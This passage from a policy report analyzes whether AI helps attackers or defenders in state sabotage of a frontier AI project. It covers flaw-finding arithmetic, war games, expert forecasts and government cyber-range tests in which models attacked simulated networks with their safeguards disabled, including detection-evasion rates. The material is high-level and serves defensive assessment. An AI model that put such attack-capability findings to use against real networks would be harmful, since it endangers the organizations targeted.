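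The same two possibilities, and the worst case for the leader, change the illustration as follows:

| Defender / attacker | Same flaws found first | Independent | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0 | about 48 | 50 |
| 0.95 / 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 / 0.8 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

A leader that deploys its tools well benefits greatly when its rival finds the same flaws, but a leader that deploys them carelessly still leaves 300 flaws open even if the rival finds none that the leader's tools missed.

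Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favor the defender. But the overlap would have to be nearly complete, which is a demanding condition. In the 0.95 / 0.8 case, to bring the expected number of flaws found only by the rival down to one, the leader's AI would have to be certain to find at least 97.5% of the flaws the rival finds, with independent chance applying only to the rest.

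A state that trails in AI also has reasons to search for flaws differently. Its intelligence services have their own hackers, and Lohn suggests that a government's classified data and tools might keep it ahead in offensive cyber AI even if it trailed in AI generally. Counting the flaws each model finds would not settle this, because it also matters which flaws they find.

### When one flaw is enough

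If an attacker needs only one working flaw to get in, having 40 is as dangerous as having 400. Against a rival that finds 80% of the flaws, the leader would have to find and repair about 99.91% of them to have a 50% chance that the rival has none left to use. On this assumption, an AI lead gives almost no protection until the search is nearly complete.

The assumption is too pessimistic for a guarded project, because an attacker usually has to get through several defenses in a row. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step on a path must work but the attacker needs only one path. It concludes that attackers have a structural advantage because the defender must account for all the paths.

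The same structure is less discouraging for a project that can choose its own layout, because extra layers can protect it well if it repairs flaws thoroughly. Suppose an attacker needs one usable flaw in each layer of defense, and the leader has left an average of five per layer. The attacker gets through any one layer about 99% of the time and through eight layers about 95% of the time, so the extra layers add almost no protection. If the leader has cut the average to half a flaw per layer, the attacker gets through one layer 39% of the time, four layers 2.4% of the time and eight layers 0.06% of the time.

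Having many routes into the project can undo this. With 100 separate routes, each with four such layers, the chance that at least one is open is about 91%. With eight layers on each, it is about 6%. These figures also assume that the layers fail independently, but a stolen administrator's account could open several at once. A leading project can close routes without any AI, by cutting connections and refusing software it does not need.

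### Lohn's asymmetries, applied to one rich target

The formula leaves out most of what happens after an attacker gets in. Lohn's catalog of nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one covers much of this. The middle column below is this report's judgment, not Lohn's, about a single rich, well-guarded target.

| Lohn's argument | Weight for a frontier AI project | What AI may change |
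|---|---|---|
| Defenders shape the network | High: the project can refuse risky software and hold dangerous commands for approval | Faster reconfiguration, unless an attacker tricks the AI in charge of it |
| Defenders can watch their networks | High: they can log almost anything without hiding | AI can read records that people now discard |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power | Very high | Defenders can run larger models than an intruder can |
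| Attack takes time | Medium: a state can prepare for years | AI shortens the slow, skilled stages |
| Attackers need one success | Medium: depends on layers and on the consequences of being caught | More attempts in the same time |
| Attackers choose when to strike | High: a long training run offers many bad moments | Quicker use of newly disclosed flaws |
| Defense requires reliability | High: nobody wants to restart a busy cluster for a patch | Better testing of patches in advance |
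| Defenders repeat the same weaknesses | Medium | One AI writing most of the code may repeat its own mistakes |

The defender's most distinctive advantage is computing power. An intruder inside the project's network must either run a small model on the victim's machines or send data out to a larger one, and both may give the intruder away. The defender can search a gigabyte of its own software openly, but an intruder would risk detection by searching it on site or sending it elsewhere. The advantage disappears for open-source software, which the rival can study on its own computers with the best model it has.

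Some arguments for an offensive advantage are weaker when a state is trying to sabotage a rival's AI project. Criminals can pick the weakest hospital or school, whereas a state trying to delay a particular project has to attack that project, though it can still choose which of the project's suppliers and staff to target. Bureaucracy slows defenders more than it slows a criminal gang, but a state that sabotages a rival also needs approvals.

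Time can favor the defender too. Lohn points out that defenders may need only a few successes if those hold off an attacker until a crisis is over, or until nobody can corrupt the finished code. A project close to completing an important run is in that position. But attackers' experience suggests that time can also help them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency, who said that his people took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and guarded it.

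Lohn reports the common wisdom that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time. He notes that this depends on many methods of attack remaining undiscovered, and AI defenders working at scale might find most of them. Software mathematically proven secure would leave even fewer, though the proofs rely on assumptions about the hardware that still need protecting.

### The cost of running AI

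Caleb Withers argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI could start to favor attackers because the best AI is becoming expensive to run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, published the paper. Most automated security tools used to need little computing power, so a defender could run them everywhere. The strongest AI increasingly depends on inference, the computation a finished model uses when it works, and performs better with more of it. A defender may be unable to afford that much computation for everything it owns, while an attacker can afford to use it on one chosen part of the defender's systems.

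The argument depends on the ratio of the budgets and on how narrowly the attacker can focus. Suppose the leader spends ten times as much running its defensive AI as the rival spends running its offensive AI, and spreads the effort evenly across the software it defends. A rival that concentrates on 10% of the software searches that part as deeply as the leader does, and at 5% it searches twice as deeply.

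The absolute cost then determines whether the leader can respond. In an invented example, a project has 1,000 software components and each costs $20,000 to search. One full pass costs $20 million, and monthly passes cost $240 million a year. A hospital group could not afford that, but a state project that spends billions could. If the rival spends $4 million searching 20 chosen components at $200,000 each, matching that depth on every component would cost the leader $200 million per pass, or $2.4 billion a year for monthly passes, which would strain even a rich project.

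A leader has cheaper options than searching everything to the same depth each month. It can re-examine only code that has changed and search most deeply where a fault could spoil a training run. It can also keep its own code private, which limits the rival's concentrated search mostly to public components. Withers's argument is therefore considerably weaker for a state project than for an ordinary company.

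Searching for flaws adds to the slowdown from hardening because it uses chips that could otherwise train models. If research slows in proportion to the computing power it loses, which is a simplification, a project that uses 5% of its computing power for defense loses 0.6 months of progress a year.

The argument still fully applies to the small firms on which a project relies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organizations that spent little on security because they assumed that attackers had little reason to target them. A minor supplier to the leading AI project can no longer assume this, and it lacks the project's chips and staff.

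Withers also argues that even with ample computing power, AI systems still make mistakes, and that these hurt a defender more than an attacker who tolerates collateral damage. If a project's defensive AI wrongly halts a training run once a month and each halt lasts a day, the project loses 12 days of training a year. The project might reasonably require human approval for such halts, but that would give an intruder more time. Withers thinks decisions about research and deployment can still affect whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

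### The economic case for defense

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that attackers of large, complex software have an economic advantage because they need only one bug that the defender has missed. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the security researcher Eric Rescorla claimed in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws attackers have. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a 2017 RAND study the most sophisticated analysis of the question. It supports Rescorla's claim but does not settle the matter.

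The case for defense starts from the same arithmetic and supposes that AI makes an exhaustive search affordable. Let each flaw cost either side $10,000 to find, and let the software have 1,000 of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the cost to an attacker who wants to hold, on average, one flaw that the defender has missed:

| Flaws the defender has removed | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost for one usable flaw |
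|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5 million | $20,000 |
| 950 | $9.5 million | $200,000 |
| 990 | $9.9 million | $1 million |
| 999 | $9.99 million | $10 million |

Going from 950 to 999 raises the defender's costs by about 5% and multiplies the attacker's by fifty. Rescorla's observation applies to the top of the table, where the defender's spending has hardly any effect, and is consistent with the bottom.

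Cheaper searching does not by itself increase the share of flaws a defender removes. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw from $10,000 to $1,000 for both sides and the defender still removes only 500 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker's cost falls from $20,000 to $2,000. The defender gains only by spending the savings on finding and removing more flaws. A fixed budget of $5 million is enough to find 500 flaws at $10,000 each, or all 1,000 at $5,000 each.

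The weakest part of this case is the assumption that each additional flaw takes the same effort to find. If each search turns up flaws at random, including ones the defender has already found, finding 99.9% of them takes about 2.3 times as much effort as finding 95%. The gap is probably larger for real software, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding*, which charts the results of Anthropic's Glasswing project, draws attention to more than 1,000 flaws still awaiting patches and to the human work involved.

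Defenders can share work in a way attackers cannot. One fix to a widely used component protects everyone who installs the fix, while an attacker who shares a flaw risks alerting the defenders. Lohn adds that the large market for defense supports economies of scale and rapid innovation. A leading AI project benefits from this shared work when it uses public software. It has to secure its private code by itself, although a rival without a stolen copy cannot easily search that code for flaws.

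### Defending by intruding first

A project's defenders can also get into the attacker's networks before the attack. Lohn lists this among the roles that only national governments play, since they have the authority and ability to penetrate rival networks, warn of an adversary's intentions and disrupt operations in advance. Companies and individuals can legally do very little of this. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the milder proposal that developers build offensive skill to find weaknesses in their own systems.

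In the flaw-finding illustration, a leader at 0.95 has missed 50 flaws, and a rival at 0.8 has found 40 of them. Searching for the last 50 is slow and expensive, but a leader that obtained the rival's list could repair all 40 at once without improving its own AI.

A trailing rival could use the same reasoning to describe its own presence in the leader's project as defensive. It would also find it hard to tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for sabotage, because both involve the same access and much the same tools. Intrusion could calm a rival if it showed that the leader's project was less threatening than feared, but it would reassure only the side that intruded.

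A rival that fears losing its access may also attack sooner. In the earlier example of a rival with a single attempt, striking now was worth 3.6 months of delay and waiting a year was worth 4.8. If the rival thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the leader will find and disable its prepared access during that year, waiting is worth less than 3.6 months and the rival should strike at once. This danger grows with the leader's skill at intrusion. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow other scholars in separating the advantage of moving first from the offense-defense balance. The distinction matters here because intruding first can make each attack less likely to succeed while giving both sides more reason to hurry.

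Scholars disagree about whether an offensive advantage makes conflict more likely. Jervis thought it does, others think offensive dominance can be stabilizing in some cases, and Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then requires little arming. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy arming and any war is large.

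That model is about arms and war, so its results may not apply to sabotage. If they do, a leading state would be worst off during the transition, when it is already spending heavily on hardening but has not yet closed enough gaps to discourage an attack.

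## War games, scenarios and expert judgment

If a leading state is worst off during the transition, it matters how long the transition lasts and what governments do in the meantime. Nobody can calculate either from the models above, so researchers have used war games, in which people play the governments, and asked experts for their judgment. Experts who address the balance between attackers and defenders mostly expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later, but they do not say when that change would happen relative to near-AGI.

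### Games in which both sides use sabotage

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis writes that the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects in two tabletop games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Based on these games, he observes that sabotage slows AI projects without stopping them, a pattern he calls stable. His observation covers physical strikes as well as espionage and cyberattacks.

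A slowdown on both sides would mostly favor the leader. Suppose the leader needs 12 more months to reach some goal and the rival needs 18. If sabotage cuts both sides' pace by a quarter, the leader finishes in 16 months and the rival in 24, so the gap grows from 6 months to 8. To finish at the same time, the rival would have to cut the leader's pace by a third while suffering no sabotage itself.

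Abecassis says that his sample is limited, and he gives no count of the games. Even if sabotage could halt a project one time in five, there would be an 11% chance of never seeing it happen in ten games. More games would not fix a second problem. Nobody attacked a real network, so a rule or an umpire decided how much damage each attack did, and the result "slowed but not stopped" may only repeat what the designers believed about sabotage. The players' choices are somewhat better evidence. Players on both sides readily turned to sabotage, although none of them risked a real war by doing so.

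The AI 2027 game shares its name with a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, China steals the weights of the leading American model, and the American president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI developer. By then China has moved much of its AI computing power into one guarded zone, cut the zone's outside connections and divided it internally. The attacks do no serious immediate damage.

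The defender in this episode is the trailing state, and isolation protects it rather than better AI. The American project has the better AI and still loses its weights. The story is therefore a better illustration of hardening than of the closing-window argument. The forecasters who wrote it chose how the attack would end, so the episode shows only that they found this outcome plausible.

### Exercises in which officials respond to a crisis

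*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises of the same name, each set on the day after an AI crisis. Participants receive a scenario that is both an emergency for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated National Security Advisor then leads them through what it means and how to respond. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

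That finding matters for sabotage because it concerns beliefs about AI rather than defenses. Two governments facing the same hardened project could decide differently whether to attack it if only one thought losing the race would be permanent. The finding also supports Mueller's advice that a leading state should avoid exaggerating what AGI would do.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, in which players act as a committee of the most senior American security officials. Rich Girven, who co-wrote one of the reports, describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a subject that is still largely speculative. The series also includes Cyber Surprise, a scenario about China that is closer to the subject of sabotage. In all of these scenarios, the crisis has already happened when play begins, so they can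 show how a victim's government might react, but not how likely the attack was or whether better defenses would have stopped it.

RAND's European branch used the same method with serving officials. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals had exploited FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. These players had more relevant experience than most, but the scenario concerned misuse of a model, not an attack on the project that built it.

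The exercise in CSIS's *Red Kraken* did include an active opponent. Members of both parties from two US House committees played Washington in a scenario that began in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. This avoids asking Americans to guess how Chinese officials think. But because the documented operations were all detected and all predate near-AGI, the agent may underrate both the operations that nobody has noticed and the ones that a desperate government would attempt for the first time.

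### How highly experts rank deterrence

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on expert judgment to rank projects that governments and companies could take on to improve AI security. The project ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

Gekker and colleagues propose a strategy for the United States, where private companies own the frontier projects and the government has not said what it would do if another state attacked them. The strategy combines a detailed, largely classified policy for officials with a shorter, vaguer public statement meant to influence adversaries. Responses to an attack might include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Gekker and colleagues think the government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove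 this in public.

The ranking came from a small group:

- Five people gave initial interviews, out of 30 invited, and helped the researchers draw up about 60 possible projects.
- Fourteen people attended a workshop and scored the projects for importance. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
- Seven more people estimated how much effort each project would take.

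The scoring also weighted strong opinions heavily. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A project that all 14 participants rated 4 would score 10, while one that two participants rated 5 and the other twelve rated 3 would score about 15. Deterrence could therefore have ranked first because a few people considered it essential. The document also ranks deterrence inconsistently, listing it first in the summary table but as number 10 for importance in the heading of its section.

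Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could increase its business. They don't list the deterrence strategy among those recommendations, so this conflict of interest probably matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda.

Deterrence is not among the ten most cost-effective projects, which are mostly smaller tasks such as setting common standards and planning incident response. Its high rank for importance suggests that these experts did not expect technical defenses alone to remove the threat of sabotage. But they scored the strategy's value without testing whether it would work. Gekker and colleagues also warn that naming AI projects as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and vulnerability, and so encourage the attacks that the policy is meant to prevent. Announcing a hardening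 program long before it is finished carries a similar risk.

### What experts expect of attack and defense

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), the consultation behind the National Academies forecast mentioned earlier, gives the fullest explanation of why attackers would gain first. It draws on the three authors' expertise and input from outside experts, but the authors alone are responsible for its content. The National Academies commissioned it as a quick guide for decision-makers, without formal findings or recommendations, so it carries less weight than a full consensus study.

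They argue that AI can cut the steps and time needed to find flaws, turn them into attacks and deceive staff. They think defense is harder to speed up because it requires checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing repairs without breaking anything. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when computers joined the internet faster than anyone learned to secure them, and note that the weaknesses left by such a gap can last a long time.

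In the longer term, they expect AI to make continuous defense possible. AI would look for flaws, repair them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents at all times, using one up-to-date picture of the whole system. According to the National Academies summary, this could favor defenders because it works better the more they can see of their own systems, and an attacker cannot easily get the same view. The consultation gives no date for the change. In the National Academies announcement, England says the main task is to shorten the interval between the two periods.

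Bliss and colleagues also report that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends, or how this changes over time. In the closing-window argument, a rival therefore could not observe when its chance of sabotage began to fall, and might act early because of a rumor. The leader might wrongly believe that it was already safe.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* reaches a similar view of the long run. One of the four competitions is cyber offense against cyber defense, where Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) expect defense to gain eventually. They call their assessment preliminary and recommend that the US military use AI to strengthen its cyber resilience. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the advantage may go to whoever manages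 the transition best. The RAND assessment covers whole armed forces, which have many old systems that a new AI project does not have.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), which offers one expert's judgment, is more concerned with what attackers gain. Sulmeyer asks why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations and identifies three characteristics that kept them tactical. AI will not change all three equally, but he expects it to ease the shortage of skilled people. For a state that trails in AI, easing that shortage could matter more than having the best model, because the state could attempt more operations at once with the experts it already has.

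### When the change might come relative to near-AGI

These forecasts agree on the order of events, but cybersecurity experts read much of the same work and the argument about compressible tasks is widely known, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. It also does not show whether a leading project will have near-AGI before or after defense gains the advantage. If defense gains the advantage first, a rival will already be losing its chance to sabotage the project when the project becomes most alarming. Otherwise, the leader will have its most valuable system while attackers still have the advantage.

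To make the compression argument more exact, suppose an attacker needs 30 days to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack, and a defender needs 30 days to repair it everywhere. Now suppose AI makes part of each side's work ten times faster.

| Who | Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 80% | 8.4 days |
| Ordinary defender | 40% | 19.2 days |
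| Project that automates most of its repairs | 90% | 5.7 days |

The ordinary defender is exposed for almost 11 days, although AI has made it faster. Better AI would hardly help. Even if AI did its 40% share instantly, the repair would still take 18 days, because people would be doing the rest. The project in the last row finishes before the attacker with the same AI.

On this reasoning, defense gains the advantage when organizations hand over enough of the repair work to AI, and the existence of a more capable model doesn't guarantee that they will. A near-AGI system could take over more of this work, including some of the coordination between teams, but only if the project lets it act without waiting for approval. A project with a single owner could make that change long before hospitals or power companies do. Its suppliers might take much longer, and a rival could attack the project through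 them in the meantime.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and the UK AI Security Institute found about eight months for cyber tasks. If those trends continue, AI agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision would arrive in roughly 2028 to 2030. Anthropic thinks AI could automate AI research as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, a leader would have a year or more to use its best models for defense before anyone had agents capable of such attacks.

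This comparison is fragile because it depends heavily on the doubling time. A tenfold increase in task length takes about 27 months if the length doubles every eight months, but only about 13 if it doubles every four, a rate close to the UK institute's May 2026 estimate. The leader may also develop such agents first and use them to test its own defenses.

A rival does not have to wait for fully autonomous agents. Its hackers can use AI for the slow parts of an operation and do the rest themselves, so AI can help attackers well before 2028. Full autonomy also has a drawback for a state that wants to delay one project without starting a war. An agent that runs unsupervised for weeks might spread to systems its operators never meant to touch, including military ones, and the leading state might see this as preparation for a much larger attack.

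## Controlled tests of AI in cyber attack and defense

Bliss and colleagues found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Controlled tests are the closest substitute. They show what each new model can do to a simulated network and roughly how long weaker models take to catch up.

### How a cyber range test works

A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers test attack or defense skill. In an attack test, researchers give a model a computer with access to the network, standard tools, a goal, and a limit on the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. The model works alone until it reaches the goal or the limit. Researchers repeat the test several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

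The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked AI cyber skills since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then gave them short, self-contained puzzles. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, is harder than either because the model has to complete many linked steps and recover from its own mistakes.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model must steal data from a protected internal database, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score a model by how far it gets, so they can compare models that never finish. AISI planted the weaknesses along the route, so a way in always exists.

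### Results from April and May 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment). This range is closer to sabotage than the first, because a computing cluster depends on power and cooling equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial control systems.

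A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of progress by itself. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them by chance about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence.

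### How fast the length of cyber tasks is growing

AISI also estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It bases this estimate on a separate set of short tasks, because two ranges are too few to fit a trend.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and the forecast of highly autonomous attack agents in 2028 to 2030 is based on that estimate. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Task length grows about 2.8 times a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

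These estimates have some serious weaknesses:

- Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.
- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.
- AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a task length at all.

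Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's estimate from data before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed. The growth in capabilities therefore seems well established, but its exact rate seems much less certain.

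### Zero Energy and the December 2026 warning

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes its next major test, which used a network with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no planted route to the goal.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. This makes it a closer stand-in for an AI project than most ranges. It has separate office, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automated protection on its machines. The models began without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

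| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve, so a perfect score does not prove that the model always succeeds. But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

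Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defense agency, had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. Expert review of a leading project's defenses could miss a route in the same way. Running the strongest available model against its own network costs the project very little by comparison.

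Several features of the test made it easier for the models to succeed. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, used machines last patched before September, and had no people or AI systems responding to alarms. It also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because that protection did not work well in the simulation.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will test models that start outside the network as well as inside. The mistake matters less for targets of state attackers than for ordinary companies, because a state can often get into a network by other means.

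In the NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy technology chief Peter Haigh urged organizations to reassess their risks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his caveats that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or could evade a capable security team.

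Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the second caveat. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Astra also failed against Irregular's "fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two testers evidently set different standards, and a leading AI project would want to know which one its own network meets.

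OpenAI classes a model as a Critical cyber risk if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability, using an unmonitored network.

### How far a trailing state might be behind

The best public measure of the gap between leading and trailing models comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025.

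The 4-to-7-month figure combines two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that test than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its time, so its lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months.

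AISI says its estimate probably understates the open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. It also says it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. It does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A trailing state's real lag could also differ from the lag of its companies' published models. Its intelligence services may have better private models and tools, as Lohn suggests. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, argues that the risk comes from the whole system, including tools and autonomy, so testing models alone understates it. The leader may also have unpublished models, which would widen the gap.

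A rival with weaker AI can make up for some of its lag by spending more on computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on the ranges keeps rising as a model uses more computation, although each further gain takes a multiple of the previous amount. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rival could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

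If cyber task length doubles every 4.7 months, a rival that lags by 4 to 7 months has a model that handles tasks roughly a third to a half as long. The effect on a particular target may be much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, never solved the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two months later, solved it in every completed run. This result implies that a defense can go from stopping every attempt to stopping none within one generation of models.

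A leading project can download its rival's published models for free, run them against its own code and networks, and fix whatever flaws they find. Tests on cyber ranges don't measure this advantage. Using the published models reveals nothing about the rival's secret tools, but it sets a minimum standard of defense that costs little to meet.

### What a lag of a few months is worth to a defender

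The NCSC expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. It uses an estimate of 4 to 6 months, which, counted from September 2026, would put the earliest between January and March 2027.

Whether that is enough time depends on how long the leader takes to find and repair the flaws in its systems. In the table, the leader starts searching as soon as it has a new model, and the rival gets an equally good model some months later. The table shows how much time the leader has left after finishing the repairs or, if it finishes too late, how long the flaws stay exposed.

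| Time to find and repair flaws | Rival 7 months behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 1 month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6.5 months to spare | 3.5 months to spare | 0.5 months to spare |
| 10 weeks | 4.7 months to spare | 1.7 months to spare | 1.3 months exposed |
| 6 months | 1 month to spare | 2 months exposed | 5 months exposed |

A four-month lag is long enough for a project that can repair its systems in weeks, but too short for a supplier that needs half a year. Frequent new models add work but do not change the time available for each round of repairs, since each generation gives the leader the same head start. A backlog builds up, however, if a new model arrives before the team has finished repairing the flaws found by the last one.

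The lag helps the defender only with flaws that the rival's current model is too weak to find. Once a flaw is public, any attacker can try to use it, so Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, not days.

If a rival stole the model's weights, its lag would shrink to the time between the leader's first use of the model and the theft, plus the time the rival needs to get the model running. The last column could then apply to a state that was far behind in building its own AI. RAND warns that a thief also gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. The thief's copy would have no working safeguards, like the Astra models in AISI's tests.

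Theft of the model's weights would do the least damage to systems the leader had already checked with the model, because a stolen copy will tend to find the same flaws and the leader may already have repaired them. The worst damage would probably come through flaws the leader had not yet repaired and through suppliers that never had access to the model. Protecting the weights is therefore part of protecting the project from sabotage. A leader should also repair its own systems before giving a new model to many users, since wider use creates more places from which someone could steal it.

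### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and later repair tests

The largest test of AI as a defender is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final. Seven teams, chosen from 42, entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help.

The final lasted about 143 hours and included 63 flaws in 24 software projects. The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI services. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, the systems had no internet access except to approved AI services and the material needed to build the systems.

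DARPA announced that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. Even if every team had spent its whole budget, each repaired flaw would have cost about $22,000, a little over twice the $10,000 assumed in the earlier example.

In the earlier illustration, a rival finds 80% of a project's 1,000 flaws. Repairing 68% of flaws would leave the rival 256 it could use, and repairing 95% would leave 40. The best public result of 2025 would therefore have helped a project greatly but still left it vulnerable to a capable state. The systems used AI models from mid-2025, and a leading project would have much better ones now.

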